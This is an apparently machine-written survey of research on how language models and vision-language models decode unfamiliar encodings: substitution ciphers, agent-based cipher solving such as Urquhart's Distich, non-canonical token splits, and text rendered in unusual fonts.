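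An ideal model of this kind predicts the next symbol by averaging over keys:

M(next symbol | text) = Σₖ M(k | text) · M(next symbol | text, k)

Huang and colleagues prove that the predictions of a model that infers the key from the text approach those of a model that knows the key, whatever the language. With d different symbols, the average gap between the predictions, measured as twice the total variation, falls to ε after about d/ε⁴ symbols, times logarithmic factors. For 26 letters and ε = 0.1, that is 260,000 letters before the logarithmic factors. This guarantee is extremely loose compared with the unicity distance of 28 letters, partly because it must hold for every language.

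Huang and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters. After 511 characters, its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model, a difference of about 0.52 nats per character. To see which key the model had inferred, they trained a probe, a small network that predicts the true character at each position from the model's internal activations, and took a majority vote of its predictions over windows of 100 characters. In the last window, 99.6% of the inferred key entries were correct on average. The model had therefore inferred almost the whole key while its log loss was still well above an ordinary model's.

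Inferring the key took much longer when the symbols were 32,000 tokens instead of characters. A random table for 32,000 tokens takes about 430,000 bits to specify, compared with 88 for the alphabet, and most tokens occur no more than once in a 512-token text.

A reader who also has some solved text doesn't need redundancy to infer the key. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on prompts that alternate ciphertext letters with their plaintext and end with a ciphertext letter for the model to decode. Each prompt used a new random key, so the model had to learn the key in context, from the prompt alone and with no change to its weights.

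The transformer did slightly better than two simple programs. One looks up letters that have already occurred, and the other also guesses the remaining letters by their frequency in English. The transformer could decode random letters too, though it needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Korrapati and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general method and not just the statistics of English.

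A plain lookup table would also need more examples, so the need for them doesn't show that the model relied on English. A few common letters recur often in English text. After 26 solved letters, the next one has about a 76% chance of having already appeared if letters follow English frequencies, but only a 64% chance if all letters are equally likely.

### Why improbable keys need more text

In these experiments, the keys were random and no key was more likely than another. A general language model, by contrast, has seen plenty of rot-13 and almost nothing in most other keys. If a key has a prior probability of w, the text has to supply about log₂(1/w) bits of evidence before the key becomes the leading candidate. (The same quantity, in nats, limits the divergence of an encoding with share w in training.) At 3.2 bits per letter, this gives:

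| Prior probability of the key | Evidence needed | Letters of English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 2 bits | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 20 bits | 6 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 bits | 9 |
| 1 in 26! | 88 bits | 28 |

The last row is the unicity distance, which is the special case in which all keys are equally likely.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) develops a general theory of this kind, treating the training data as a mixture of tasks in which each task's frequency serves as its prior probability. In this theory, a model makes errors either because it fails to identify the task from the prompt or because it learned too little from its limited training data to perform well on new tasks.

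Azizian and Hasan find that heavy tails in the task distribution, which make unusual tasks less rare, help a model identify those tasks but make it generalise less well when training data is limited. The first effect can be large. Six units from the centre, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has about 360,000 times the density of a standard normal distribution, so a model with the heavier-tailed prior would need about 18 bits less evidence to identify a task that far out.

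For ciphers, this suggests that training on a wide variety of keys should shorten the prompt a model needs for an unusual key. Azizian and Hasan tested their theory on numerical sequences, such as a quantity that fluctuates around an average, not on language or ciphers. The formula also describes an ideal reasoner, but a real model may fail to use the evidence in its prompt.

### General models with only a prompt

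Fang and colleagues' cipher test measures how much of this evidence ordinary language models use. They gave each model 20 solved examples, chosen wherever possible to include the tokens replaced in the test question. The figures below show how many percentage points higher accuracy was with a fixed table of replacements than with random replacements.

| Task (share of vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
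|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SST-2 (50%) | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Amazon reviews (60%) | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Sentence completion, HellaSwag (30%) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Pronouns, WinoGrande (10%) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The average gain is about 3 points. For Llama on Amazon reviews, the gain grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50, which is consistent with more text revealing more of the key. On the sentence and pronoun tasks, extra examples made little difference. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, was more accurate overall but didn't gain more from the fixed table.

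Even these gains may overstate how much the models decoded. If "today" always replaces "love", a model can learn from the examples that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive, without decoding "today" as "love". Fang and colleagues looked for the original tokens in the models' intermediate layers and found only weak signs of them.

*RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied how models learn a new language from a prompt, but it also tested decoding directly, with both the key and the language unknown. To create languages that no model could have seen, it applied substitution ciphers to existing ones, shuffling vowels and consonants separately so that the words still looked natural. The French sentence "Ceci est une phrase d'exemple" became "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ" in an invented language called Gerestal.

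The experiment works only if the model can't simply undo the cipher, so Bafna and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They gave it 150 texts based on Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish, and told it to guess the language, work out the cipher, recover the original and translate it into English. In every language, the recovered texts scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, which is close to what unrelated text would score.

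GPT-5.1 usually guessed that the original language was English. It often identified Polish correctly, but its decoding was no better. When the prompt included word meanings, the model tended to translate them into the language it had guessed instead of looking for a key.

Lack of information doesn't explain this failure, at least for the languages in Latin script. The texts came from a collection of paragraphs, which are usually far longer than the unicity distance. Not knowing the language adds little to the amount of text needed, because choosing among 7,000 languages takes about 13 bits, or about four more letters at the redundancy of English. Shen and Smith also trained a version of ALICE on several languages, and it outperformed earlier systems on a real historical cipher without any information about the language.

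GPT-5.1 didn't break these ciphers with a prompt alone, but this result doesn't show that it couldn't do so under other conditions. Bafna and colleagues write that a model might succeed with suitable training, more specific instructions and enough text.

### Searching for a key and checking it

An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools over many steps, can try a key, look at the result and try another. Programs did this before large language models, including one from 2013 in Shen and Smith's comparison. It searches for keys and scores each result by how common its six-letter sequences are in normal text. It got 22% of characters wrong in texts under 128 characters but none in longer ones. Such a program needs statistics about ordinary language, but no experience with ciphers. An agent that can write and run one could probably solve many of the ciphers that GPT-5.1 failed to read.

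The search can also extend to the type of cipher. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes a case from August 2026. Jaff, who works at the AI evaluation company Vals AI, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to find and solve an unsolved historical cipher. The model considered several candidates and chose two lines of 32 numbers each that the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart printed in 1653. ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017) includes Urquhart's encrypted poems. Claude solved the two lines in 44 minutes, using 176,000 tokens and no further help.

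The Distich comes after a set of 32 petitions in Urquhart's book, and each number points to a word in one of them. The first number in a line gives a word in the first petition, the second number a word in the second petition, and so on. The initials of these words spell the message. The Distich is therefore not a substitution cipher. The number 3 stands for G, R, E, O and A in the first line alone, which explains why earlier attempts to match numbers with letters failed.

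The first line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second asks God to make him "supreme ruler of this land". Several details support this solution:

- The message has exactly 32 letters in each line, and the lines rhyme.
- Urquhart was a committed royalist.
- The poem printed with the cipher promises that readers will find their "own heart's wishes" in it, and the petitions are full of wishes.

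The strongest evidence is that a wrong rule would almost never produce readable English. Even if each letter has only 2.5 bits of redundancy, the chance that 64 random initials would read as English is about one in 2¹⁶⁰. Trying a billion wrong rules would raise that chance only to about one in 2¹³⁰.

Claude also applied the idea to a longer cipher in another of Urquhart's books. The cipher's 285 numbers point to words on successive pages, and the result is a rhyming royalist prayer with nine unreadable letters. This solution is less exact, with 231 of the 275 readable positions matching exactly and the other 44 off by one to three words. Jaff attributes these 44 to differences in transcription, such as hyphenated words. The numbering also slips by one page partway through.

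The main published objection is about the source of the Distich, not the rule. Readers of the blog Schneier on Security (2026) pointed out that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book doesn't contain the cipher, but one of them, posting as kjfriedo, reported that a copy in the National Library of Scotland does. A separate article by kjfriedo, *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, confirms that the rule reproduces all 64 letters with the text of an 1834 edition. David Oranchak, who makes videos about codebreaking, checked both of Claude's solutions and found in November that they appear to be correct.

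The Distich is good evidence that an agent can solve an unfamiliar cipher whose solution it can't have remembered. It doesn't show how often agents succeed, because Claude chose a cipher that looked manageable and Jaff had steered it away from the hardest ones. Over the previous months, Jaff had tried other leading models without getting a verified solution.

### Why checking weakens the link with unfamiliarity

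Suppose a model finds the right key in 1% of its attempts. If it answers after one attempt, its error rate is 99%. If it can make 300 independent attempts and recognise the right key, its error rate is about 5%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If a less familiar cipher lowers the success rate to 0.01% per attempt, the model needs about 30,000 attempts to reach the same error rate. Given enough time, the model therefore needs more computation to decode a less familiar cipher but is no less accurate. This fits o1's longer reasoning on the rarer shift cipher.

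Checking a decoding works because the plaintext is usually familiar even when the encoding isn't. A model that has never seen a particular key can still distinguish English such as "at noon" from ciphertext such as "qj deed". The input divergence doesn't indicate whether such a check is available.

The error remains high if the model never tries the right kind of rule, no matter how many attempts it makes. It also remains high if the check on each reading is unreliable. A search through the keys for a 20-letter message can turn up millions of plausible but wrong readings.

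Nine letters in Urquhart's longer cipher, "conerthto", are unreadable. Claude suspected a slip by Urquhart or a printing error, while a reader on Schneier on Security proposed that "Conerth" is an old spelling of a family name. Nine letters are too few to determine which explanation is right.

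## Familiar text split into unfamiliar tokens

Ordinary text becomes an unfamiliar input if it is split into tokens in a way that never occurred in training. Measured by KL divergence, this shift is as large as the shift to an unseen cipher, because the training and test inputs have disjoint supports. Yet some models lose only a few percent of their accuracy on text split this way.

### One text, many token sequences

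Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to build their list of tokens. BPE starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gives the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

The same list of tokens allows many other splits, which are called non-canonical. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate this with a small made-up vocabulary:

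| Split | Tokens for "revolution" |
|---|---|
| Canonical | revolution |
| Random | re · v · ol · ution |
| Single characters | r · e · v · o · l · u · t · i · o · n |

A ten-letter word has up to 2⁹ = 512 splits, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. The canonical split isn't always the one a person would choose. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are also tokens.

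Normally tokenized training data never contains non-canonical splits, however large the dataset is. A few models' training data does include them. For example, DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some punctuation tokens during training.

Splitting familiar text into unfamiliar tokens is an unusually clean test of how a model handles an unfamiliar encoding. Joining the tokens recovers the original text exactly, and unlike with a letter cipher, the model doesn't have to infer a key. The Bayes error is therefore no higher than with the usual tokens, so any additional errors are due to the model.

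### Results on English benchmarks

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models, without extra training, on 20 benchmarks, including science questions, school mathematics and reading comprehension. They gave each model the same prompts as canonical tokens, as random splits and as single characters. They sampled the random splits uniformly from all splits finer than the canonical one. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept on average.

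| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages can make a model look more robust than it is, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its score but only 19% of its advantage over guessing. Qwen's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 94.4% to 90.8%, so guessing does not explain its robustness there.

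Benchmark scores also measure decoding only indirectly. Zheng and colleagues tested it more directly by splitting single words into characters and asking Llama to repeat each word, correcting any typos. Llama got 92% of the words right. The words were common, but the model had no surrounding sentence to help it guess them.

### Distance from the canonical split

Zheng and colleagues measured how far a split departs from the canonical one by its length ratio, which is its number of tokens divided by the canonical number. In the example above, the random split of "revolution" has a ratio of 4 and the split into single characters has a ratio of 10. They produced a range of ratios with BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a chosen probability. Average performance fell as the ratio rose (p = 0.003 for the correlation).

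Steger and colleagues found the same trend in a Llama model of about one billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on puzzles about the letters in words. Its accuracy fell as they added more splits.

The length ratio compares two token sequences for the same text, whereas a divergence compares how probable sequences are in training and in the test. If training contains only canonical splits, D(Q‖P) is infinite and the total variation is 1, whether the test splits one word per page unusually or breaks every word into characters. Neither quantity can therefore account for the gradual decline that Zheng and colleagues found.

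The divergence from the model's own distribution, D(Q‖M), is still finite. Vieira and colleagues measured how much probability models give to non-canonical sequences. Let Z be the probability that a text the model generates is canonical throughout. Ruling out all other sequences lowers the model's divergence from ordinary tokenized text by −log Z. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was about 1.4 bits per text, so Z is about 38%, and more than half of the texts it generates would contain at least one non-canonical split.

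This doesn't give the divergence for the randomly split prompts. Comparing that divergence with accuracy would require the model's log loss on those prompts, which Zheng and colleagues don't report.

### Unfamiliar splits that help

The length ratio isn't a reliable predictor for every task either. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849 · 207 · 991 · 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, giving 8 · 492 · 079 · 913, which lines the groups up with the thousands and millions. Both splits have four tokens, so the length ratio is 1, but the unfamiliar split raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

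Single characters also helped Llama on three other tasks:

| Task | Canonical | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |

These gains aren't typical, because Zheng and colleagues designed the tasks to depend on spelling, which whole-word tokens hide from the model. Single characters also don't help on every task that involves spelling. With them, Llama's score fell by 15 points on CUTE, an existing benchmark that includes editing the letters in words.

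### Base and instruction-tuned models

The three models in the English benchmark tests had been trained to follow instructions. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, respond very differently. When Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions split into single characters, at most 32% of the words they produced were common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear".

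Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example instructions and responses. Zheng and colleagues repeated this stage on a small Llama model and varied the training data. With normal data, 79% of the words in its replies to character-split instructions were common English words. The share fell to 7% when they removed the formatting that separates the instruction from the response, and to 18% when they kept the formatting but replaced each instruction with the opening of an ordinary response. The model therefore seems to need examples in which the instruction and the response are separate turns of a conversation.

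The base version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated 91% of the character-split words correctly, almost the same as the instruction-tuned version, so the base models' garbled output doesn't mean that they failed to decode the input. But neither version could reliably tell a correctly spelled word split into single characters from a real misspelling. They chose correctly 48% and 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

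Zheng and colleagues suggest that both the base model and the instruction-tuned model understand the words but treat them as misspelled. The base model then continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model answers in normal English. Judging decoding by output quality would therefore greatly overstate the base model's decoding error.

### Other languages

English may be an easy case, since it usually makes up a large part of the text used to build tokenizers and train models. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages. The six tasks covered mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning. The table shows the average scores and the share of the score lost with each kind of split.

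| Model | Canonical score | Loss, random splits | Loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama and Qwen performed about equally well with canonical tokens, but Llama lost twice as much with random splits. Robustness therefore doesn't depend only on general ability. Llama's loss was also about twice the 12% that Zheng and colleagues found for the same model in English, though the tasks and the method of drawing random splits differed.

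The languages that lose the most accuracy differ by model. On science questions, finer splits hurt Qwen most in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian, and Gemma most in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. Llama's accuracy dropped sharply even in German, French and Portuguese. English was comparatively stable in all three models. Thai was the most sensitive language in a separate test, in which Ghosh and Jyothi used the models' internal representations to match sentences with their translations.

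Ghosh and Jyothi attribute the differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical split. They report that languages whose words are already broken into more pieces are more sensitive to changes in the split. To test this, they used regressions to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly after its text was split randomly. In English, the model was more likely to answer incorrectly when the text was more fragmented, even after accounting for whether it had answered correctly with the canonical split.

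These regressions are weak evidence about differences between languages, because each one compares questions within a single language. The association with fragmentation was strong in English and Chinese but much weaker in Basque, one of the languages that lost most. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they haven't separated fragmentation from other possible causes, such as the amount of training text in each language.

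A tokenizer that already splits text heavily can also leave little room to split it further. Qwen's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid splits, compared with about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. Splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy on the Gujarati science questions from 54.3% to 52.8%, while Gemma's fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

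To check whether the losses came simply from longer inputs, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with non-canonical splits that had at most 5% more tokens than the canonical split. Accuracy still fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian and 4.5 in Basque, but by only 0.1 in English, and it rose slightly in French. They conclude that changing the token boundaries lowers accuracy by itself.

However, the average loss over 24 languages in this test was about 3 points, less than half the loss that unrestricted random splits caused in any of the three models. The extra tokens may therefore account for much of the loss. Another possible explanation is that splits of nearly the canonical length leave more words intact.

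### Why models can read splits they have never seen

One possible reason is that ordinary training text already teaches models how tokens are spelled. A typo, a line break or a different ending can change how a word is split. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". To predict text well, a model has to learn that these different token sequences are related. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which the variants of a single word involve 22 distinct tokens. Rare words also give models practice at combining short tokens.

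Models learn a good deal about spelling. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of its own tokens correctly, but Amber 6.7B spelled only 59%. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) investigated where this knowledge comes from. They trained small models on altered text, then tested whether the letters in a token could be identified from the models' representations of it.

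Accuracy on these tests was 66.7% with normal text, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing each token with a fixed random string, which breaks the link between spelling and meaning, lowered accuracy to 53.8%. When every letter was random, accuracy was still 58.2%, because the tokenizer's merge rules leave patterns in the order of tokens. Sato and Sasano didn't vary the number of misspellings or test unfamiliar splits, so their results show how models can learn spelling but not whether misspellings make models robust.

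Two of the studies varied the splits in training. When Steger and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama model on canonical tokens only, uniformly random splits lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points, from 94.0%. When they included a moderate number of random splits in the fine-tuning, the drop was only 0.5 points. Training on random splits can therefore remove nearly all of the drop, at least on these puzzles.

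Ghosh and Jyothi had less success with Qwen3 8B. They fine-tuned it on English science questions, with each question split into tokens in 30 different ways. Its accuracy on random splits, averaged over all languages, rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But fine-tuning on 30 identical copies of each question with the canonical split raised it to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from the additional training. The relative loss from random splits stayed at about 9%.

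Another explanation is that models combine the pieces of a word into the same internal representation that they use for the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this by splitting single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checking whether the model's internal state at the last piece was closest to the token for the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, this was true in at least one layer for 93% of the split words and 66% of words with typos.

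The lower figure for typos doesn't settle whether models learn to handle odd splits from the misspellings in their training data. If they did, we might expect them to do well on typos, but a typo changes the letters as well as the tokens, so some of the information about the word is lost.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models use these whole-word representations. They gave three models text split into single characters and removed the part of the internal state that pointed towards the original word's token. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed it from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started in the late layers. This is good evidence that the models rely on recovered words early in processing.

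Yang and colleagues also prevented the characters of each word from exchanging information in the first five layers, and the models recovered fewer words. Blocking this exchange from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially. This result is less specific, because the blocking would harm any method that reads the letters of a word together.

The number of recovered words doesn't predict accuracy across model families. On ARC-Easy, Yang and colleagues could recover 54% of the original tokens from Qwen 2.5 7B and 70% from Llama 3.2 3B. But when the text was split into single characters, Qwen lost 2.3 points of accuracy while Llama lost 35.8. Within a family, models that recovered more words in their early layers lost less accuracy, but these were also the larger models.

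## Text shown as images in unfamiliar fonts

A new font changes the image of a text without changing its letters. In a clean font every letter has its own shape, so the Bayes error is practically zero, as it was for unusual token splits. Yet some models lose many points of accuracy when a question appears in a different font, even if they can transcribe the text almost perfectly.

### How a vision-language model reads

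A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Most open models of this kind work in three steps:

1. The model cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 pixels wide.
2. A visual encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, called visual features, which capture shapes such as strokes and curves.
3. The language model receives these features alongside any text tokens and writes its answer one token at a time.

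An unfamiliar font affects the first step of processing because it changes the pixels in nearly every patch that contains writing. This can cause an error in seeing, reading or reasoning. If the encoder gives a curly "n" and a curly "m" almost the same features, the language model can distinguish "noon" from "moon" only by context. If the features differ, the language model may still fail to match them to the right letters. Even if it identifies every letter, it may answer the question wrongly. All three kinds of error lower task accuracy, although a reasoning error isn't a decoding error.

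### Recognisers trained on fixed fonts

Older text recognition programs learned the letter shapes of their training fonts and did badly on others. In *Adaptive Text Recognition through Visual Matching*, Zhang, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) proposed a system that instead learns whether two shapes match. Its first network receives a line of text and a picture of each letter of the alphabet, and computes how similar each position in the line is to each example letter. A second network turns these similarities into a string.

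Zhang and colleagues compared it with four conventional recognisers on 251 fonts that were absent from training. The table shows the character error rates.

| Recogniser | 50 training fonts | 200 training fonts |
|---|---|---|
| Four conventional recognisers | 16.2–19.2% | 9.1–10.5% |
| Visual matching, example letters from a training font | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Visual matching, example letters from the test font | 9.4% | 5.6% |

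For the middle row, the program chose the training font whose letters gave the most clear-cut matches, so it needed no examples of the new font.

Adding hand-drawn characters from 30 other alphabets to the training data lowered the error from 5.6% to 3.5%. The training data still contained none of the test fonts, so D(Q‖P) was infinite before and after the addition.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote English text in the characters of 20 alphabets absent from the network's training data. This amounts to a substitution cipher in pictures, with the example letters as the key. The character error rate was 7.9%. Adding a simple statistical model of English cut it to 1.8%, because knowing which texts are probable helps correct misread letters, as it does with ciphers.

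Conventional text-recognition programs can still fail on decorative lettering. *FontUse* (2026) reports that Tesseract, a widely used recognition engine, had a character error rate of 72% on 100 images with highly stylised fonts.

### The same questions as text and as images

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven vision-language models the same questions as text and as images. The largest gaps in accuracy were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This table shows four models' accuracy on GSM8K. For the third column, the image also contained the words "Please think step-by-step." For the last column, the model transcribed the image, then answered from its transcript.

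| Model | Text | Image | Image, told to reason | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 73.2% | 55.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B could evidently read the problems, since it solved nearly all of them from its own transcripts. Sun and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy on images to a lack of reasoning. Its answers averaged 617 characters when the problem was given as text and 32 when it was given as an image. On one problem about a hiker's speed, it worked through the text version correctly but answered the image version with only a wrong number.

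This explanation doesn't fit every model equally well. InternVL3-8B wrote slightly longer answers for images than for text (142 words versus 131) but still lost 35 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully establish the cause.

One experiment compared a standard font with a monospaced font, a font that imitates handwriting (Priestacy), and the standard font in inverted colours. These choices changed accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and the handwriting font caused the largest losses. It changed accuracy significantly in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The monospaced font did so in 11, but it didn't lower accuracy on average.

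Sun and colleagues then checked whether misreading explained the losses with the handwriting font. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B only to transcribe images of 50 questions from each of three benchmarks. The character error rate was between 0.5% and 1.7%, and the word error rate between 0.9% and 6.1%. Questions with more misread words were not significantly more likely to get a wrong answer.

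The check makes widespread misreading unlikely, but it has limits:

- At a word error rate of 2%, a 50-word question contains one misread word on average. If that word is a number in a mathematics problem, the answer will probably be wrong.
- With 50 questions, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. All three correlations for InternVL3-8B pointed in the expected direction, and the strongest was 0.21.
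- Most of the samples show no clear loss to explain. In five of the six, accuracy with the handwriting font was at least as high as the same model's accuracy on the whole benchmark in the standard font.

The exception is InternVL3-8B on ARC, a set of science questions, where accuracy was 68% with the handwriting font and 90% with the standard one. The character error rate was only 0.8%, which seems too low to account for a loss of 22 points. This comparison is rough because the sample is small.

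As a remedy, Sun and colleagues collected a model's correct solutions to problems given as text, then trained the same model to write those solutions when the problems were given as images. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on mathematics images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to its accuracy on text. The training changed only the language model, so the visual encoder must already have captured nearly everything needed to read the problems. These results are for the standard rendering and don't show whether the remedy works for the handwriting font.

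### Small type and brush lettering

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, many of them about an accompanying picture. Each question appears both as text and as an image of that text, in one of four fonts and at one of four sizes. The gap between scores on the text and image versions ranged from 0.3 points for one version of MiMo-VL-7B to 31 points for NEO-9B. Among commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower on the image versions and GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower.

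GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, one of the stronger open models of its size, had an overall gap of 3.1 points. The gap was 7.7 points for text in 9-point type and 9.2 points for text in Brush Script, a font that imitates brush lettering. The gap nearly disappeared with ordinary fonts or larger letters. Brush Script appears in 479 of the 1,500 questions, so a 9.2-point gap on those alone would account for about 2.9 of the 3.1 points.

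In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions in different fonts and sizes. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was 76.0% with text and as follows with images:

| Letter size | Arial | Brush Script |
|---|---|---|
| 16 point | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| 32 point | 72.6% | 72.3% |
| 48 point | 74.3% | 74.0% |

Brush Script lowered scores by four points at the smallest of these sizes and by almost nothing at the other two. Its letters have the same shapes at every size, so the loss must depend on the number of pixels per letter as well as on how unfamiliar the shapes are.

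Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between text and image mainly to weak text recognition, while Sun and colleagues attribute it to a lack of reasoning. The difference may come from the tasks. When Qwen3-VL-8B worked from its own transcript in the study by Sun and colleagues, it recovered all the accuracy it had lost on mathematics. On MMLU, its accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 73.6%, compared with 78.4% on the original text. Errors in the transcript are the most likely reason for the remaining gap. Many MMLU questions need little calculation, so a model loses less accuracy by answering immediately, and a misread term can change the answer.

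### Why an earlier study found no effect of font

By contrast, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, found that colour and resolution affected performance but font did not. They showed 15 models 1,085 exam questions in DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font, at three resolutions and in several colours.

Sun and colleagues say this contradicts their result, and suggest the studies differ because they measured different things. Van Sprang and colleagues focused on consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer to a question in every format. This explanation seems incomplete. If a font turned many right answers into wrong ones, those answers would no longer match the ones given for text, and consistency would fall too.

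Two other differences probably matter more. Van Sprang and colleagues counted only questions whose letters and digits the model had transcribed perfectly, which excludes errors caused by misreading the font. They also told the models to reason step by step. In the other study, that instruction recovered most of the accuracy that some models had lost on images. The earlier result therefore applies to text that a model has read correctly and been told to reason about, and a font can still lower accuracy when either condition fails.

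### Two texts in one image

Models can fail to read text that people read easily. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* with 300 images, each containing two short, superimposed texts. One text is drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

Ten people took part, and they read both texts correctly in 96.0% of the images. Six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read mostly the outlined text, even when the prompt explained the trick and told them how to find the other one:

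| Reader and image size | Outlined text correct | Shaded text correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Models with the explanation, 512 × 512 | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% |
| People, 64 × 64 pixels | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models with the explanation, 64 × 64 | 0% | 95.0–100% |

The models could read the shaded letters once the image was small enough that the outlines vanished, so their failure at the larger size came from the combination of the two layers. Some models read a few of the shaded letters correctly and guessed the rest, but most of their wrong answers were unrelated to the shaded text.

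An agent that can edit images could probably read both texts by making a smaller copy of the image. The copy contains less information but is easier to decode for this purpose. İncidelen and colleagues used only one style of lettering, so results may differ for other overlapping texts, such as stamps and watermarks on documents.

### Reading a font and naming it

Recognising what a text says is a different task from recognising its font. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, asked 15 models to name the font, size, style and colour of text in images. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Most models got nearly every colour right. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, named the font correctly 80.8% of the time, but most scored below 50%. No model scored above 34% on style (bold, italic, both or neither).

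The content of a text can also override its appearance. On another benchmark, where the text spelled out the name of a font other than its own, all the Qwen models fell to chance level. They tended to answer with the font named in the text.

The plaintext is the same in every font, so a model could read it perfectly without recognising the font. Low scores on this test are therefore not decoding errors. Zhou and colleagues say the scores are low because training images rarely come with a description of their typography, not because the fonts are missing from the training data. After training on 3,000 labelled examples, Qwen3-VL-8B named 52.8% of fonts correctly, up from 36.8%, but its score on style hardly changed.

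### Mismatch with the training images

Sun and colleagues suggest that models do badly on some renderings because these differ from the images in their training data. They describe the handwriting font as out-of-distribution and the monospaced font as common in training. But they didn't measure how often either font occurs in the tested models' training data.

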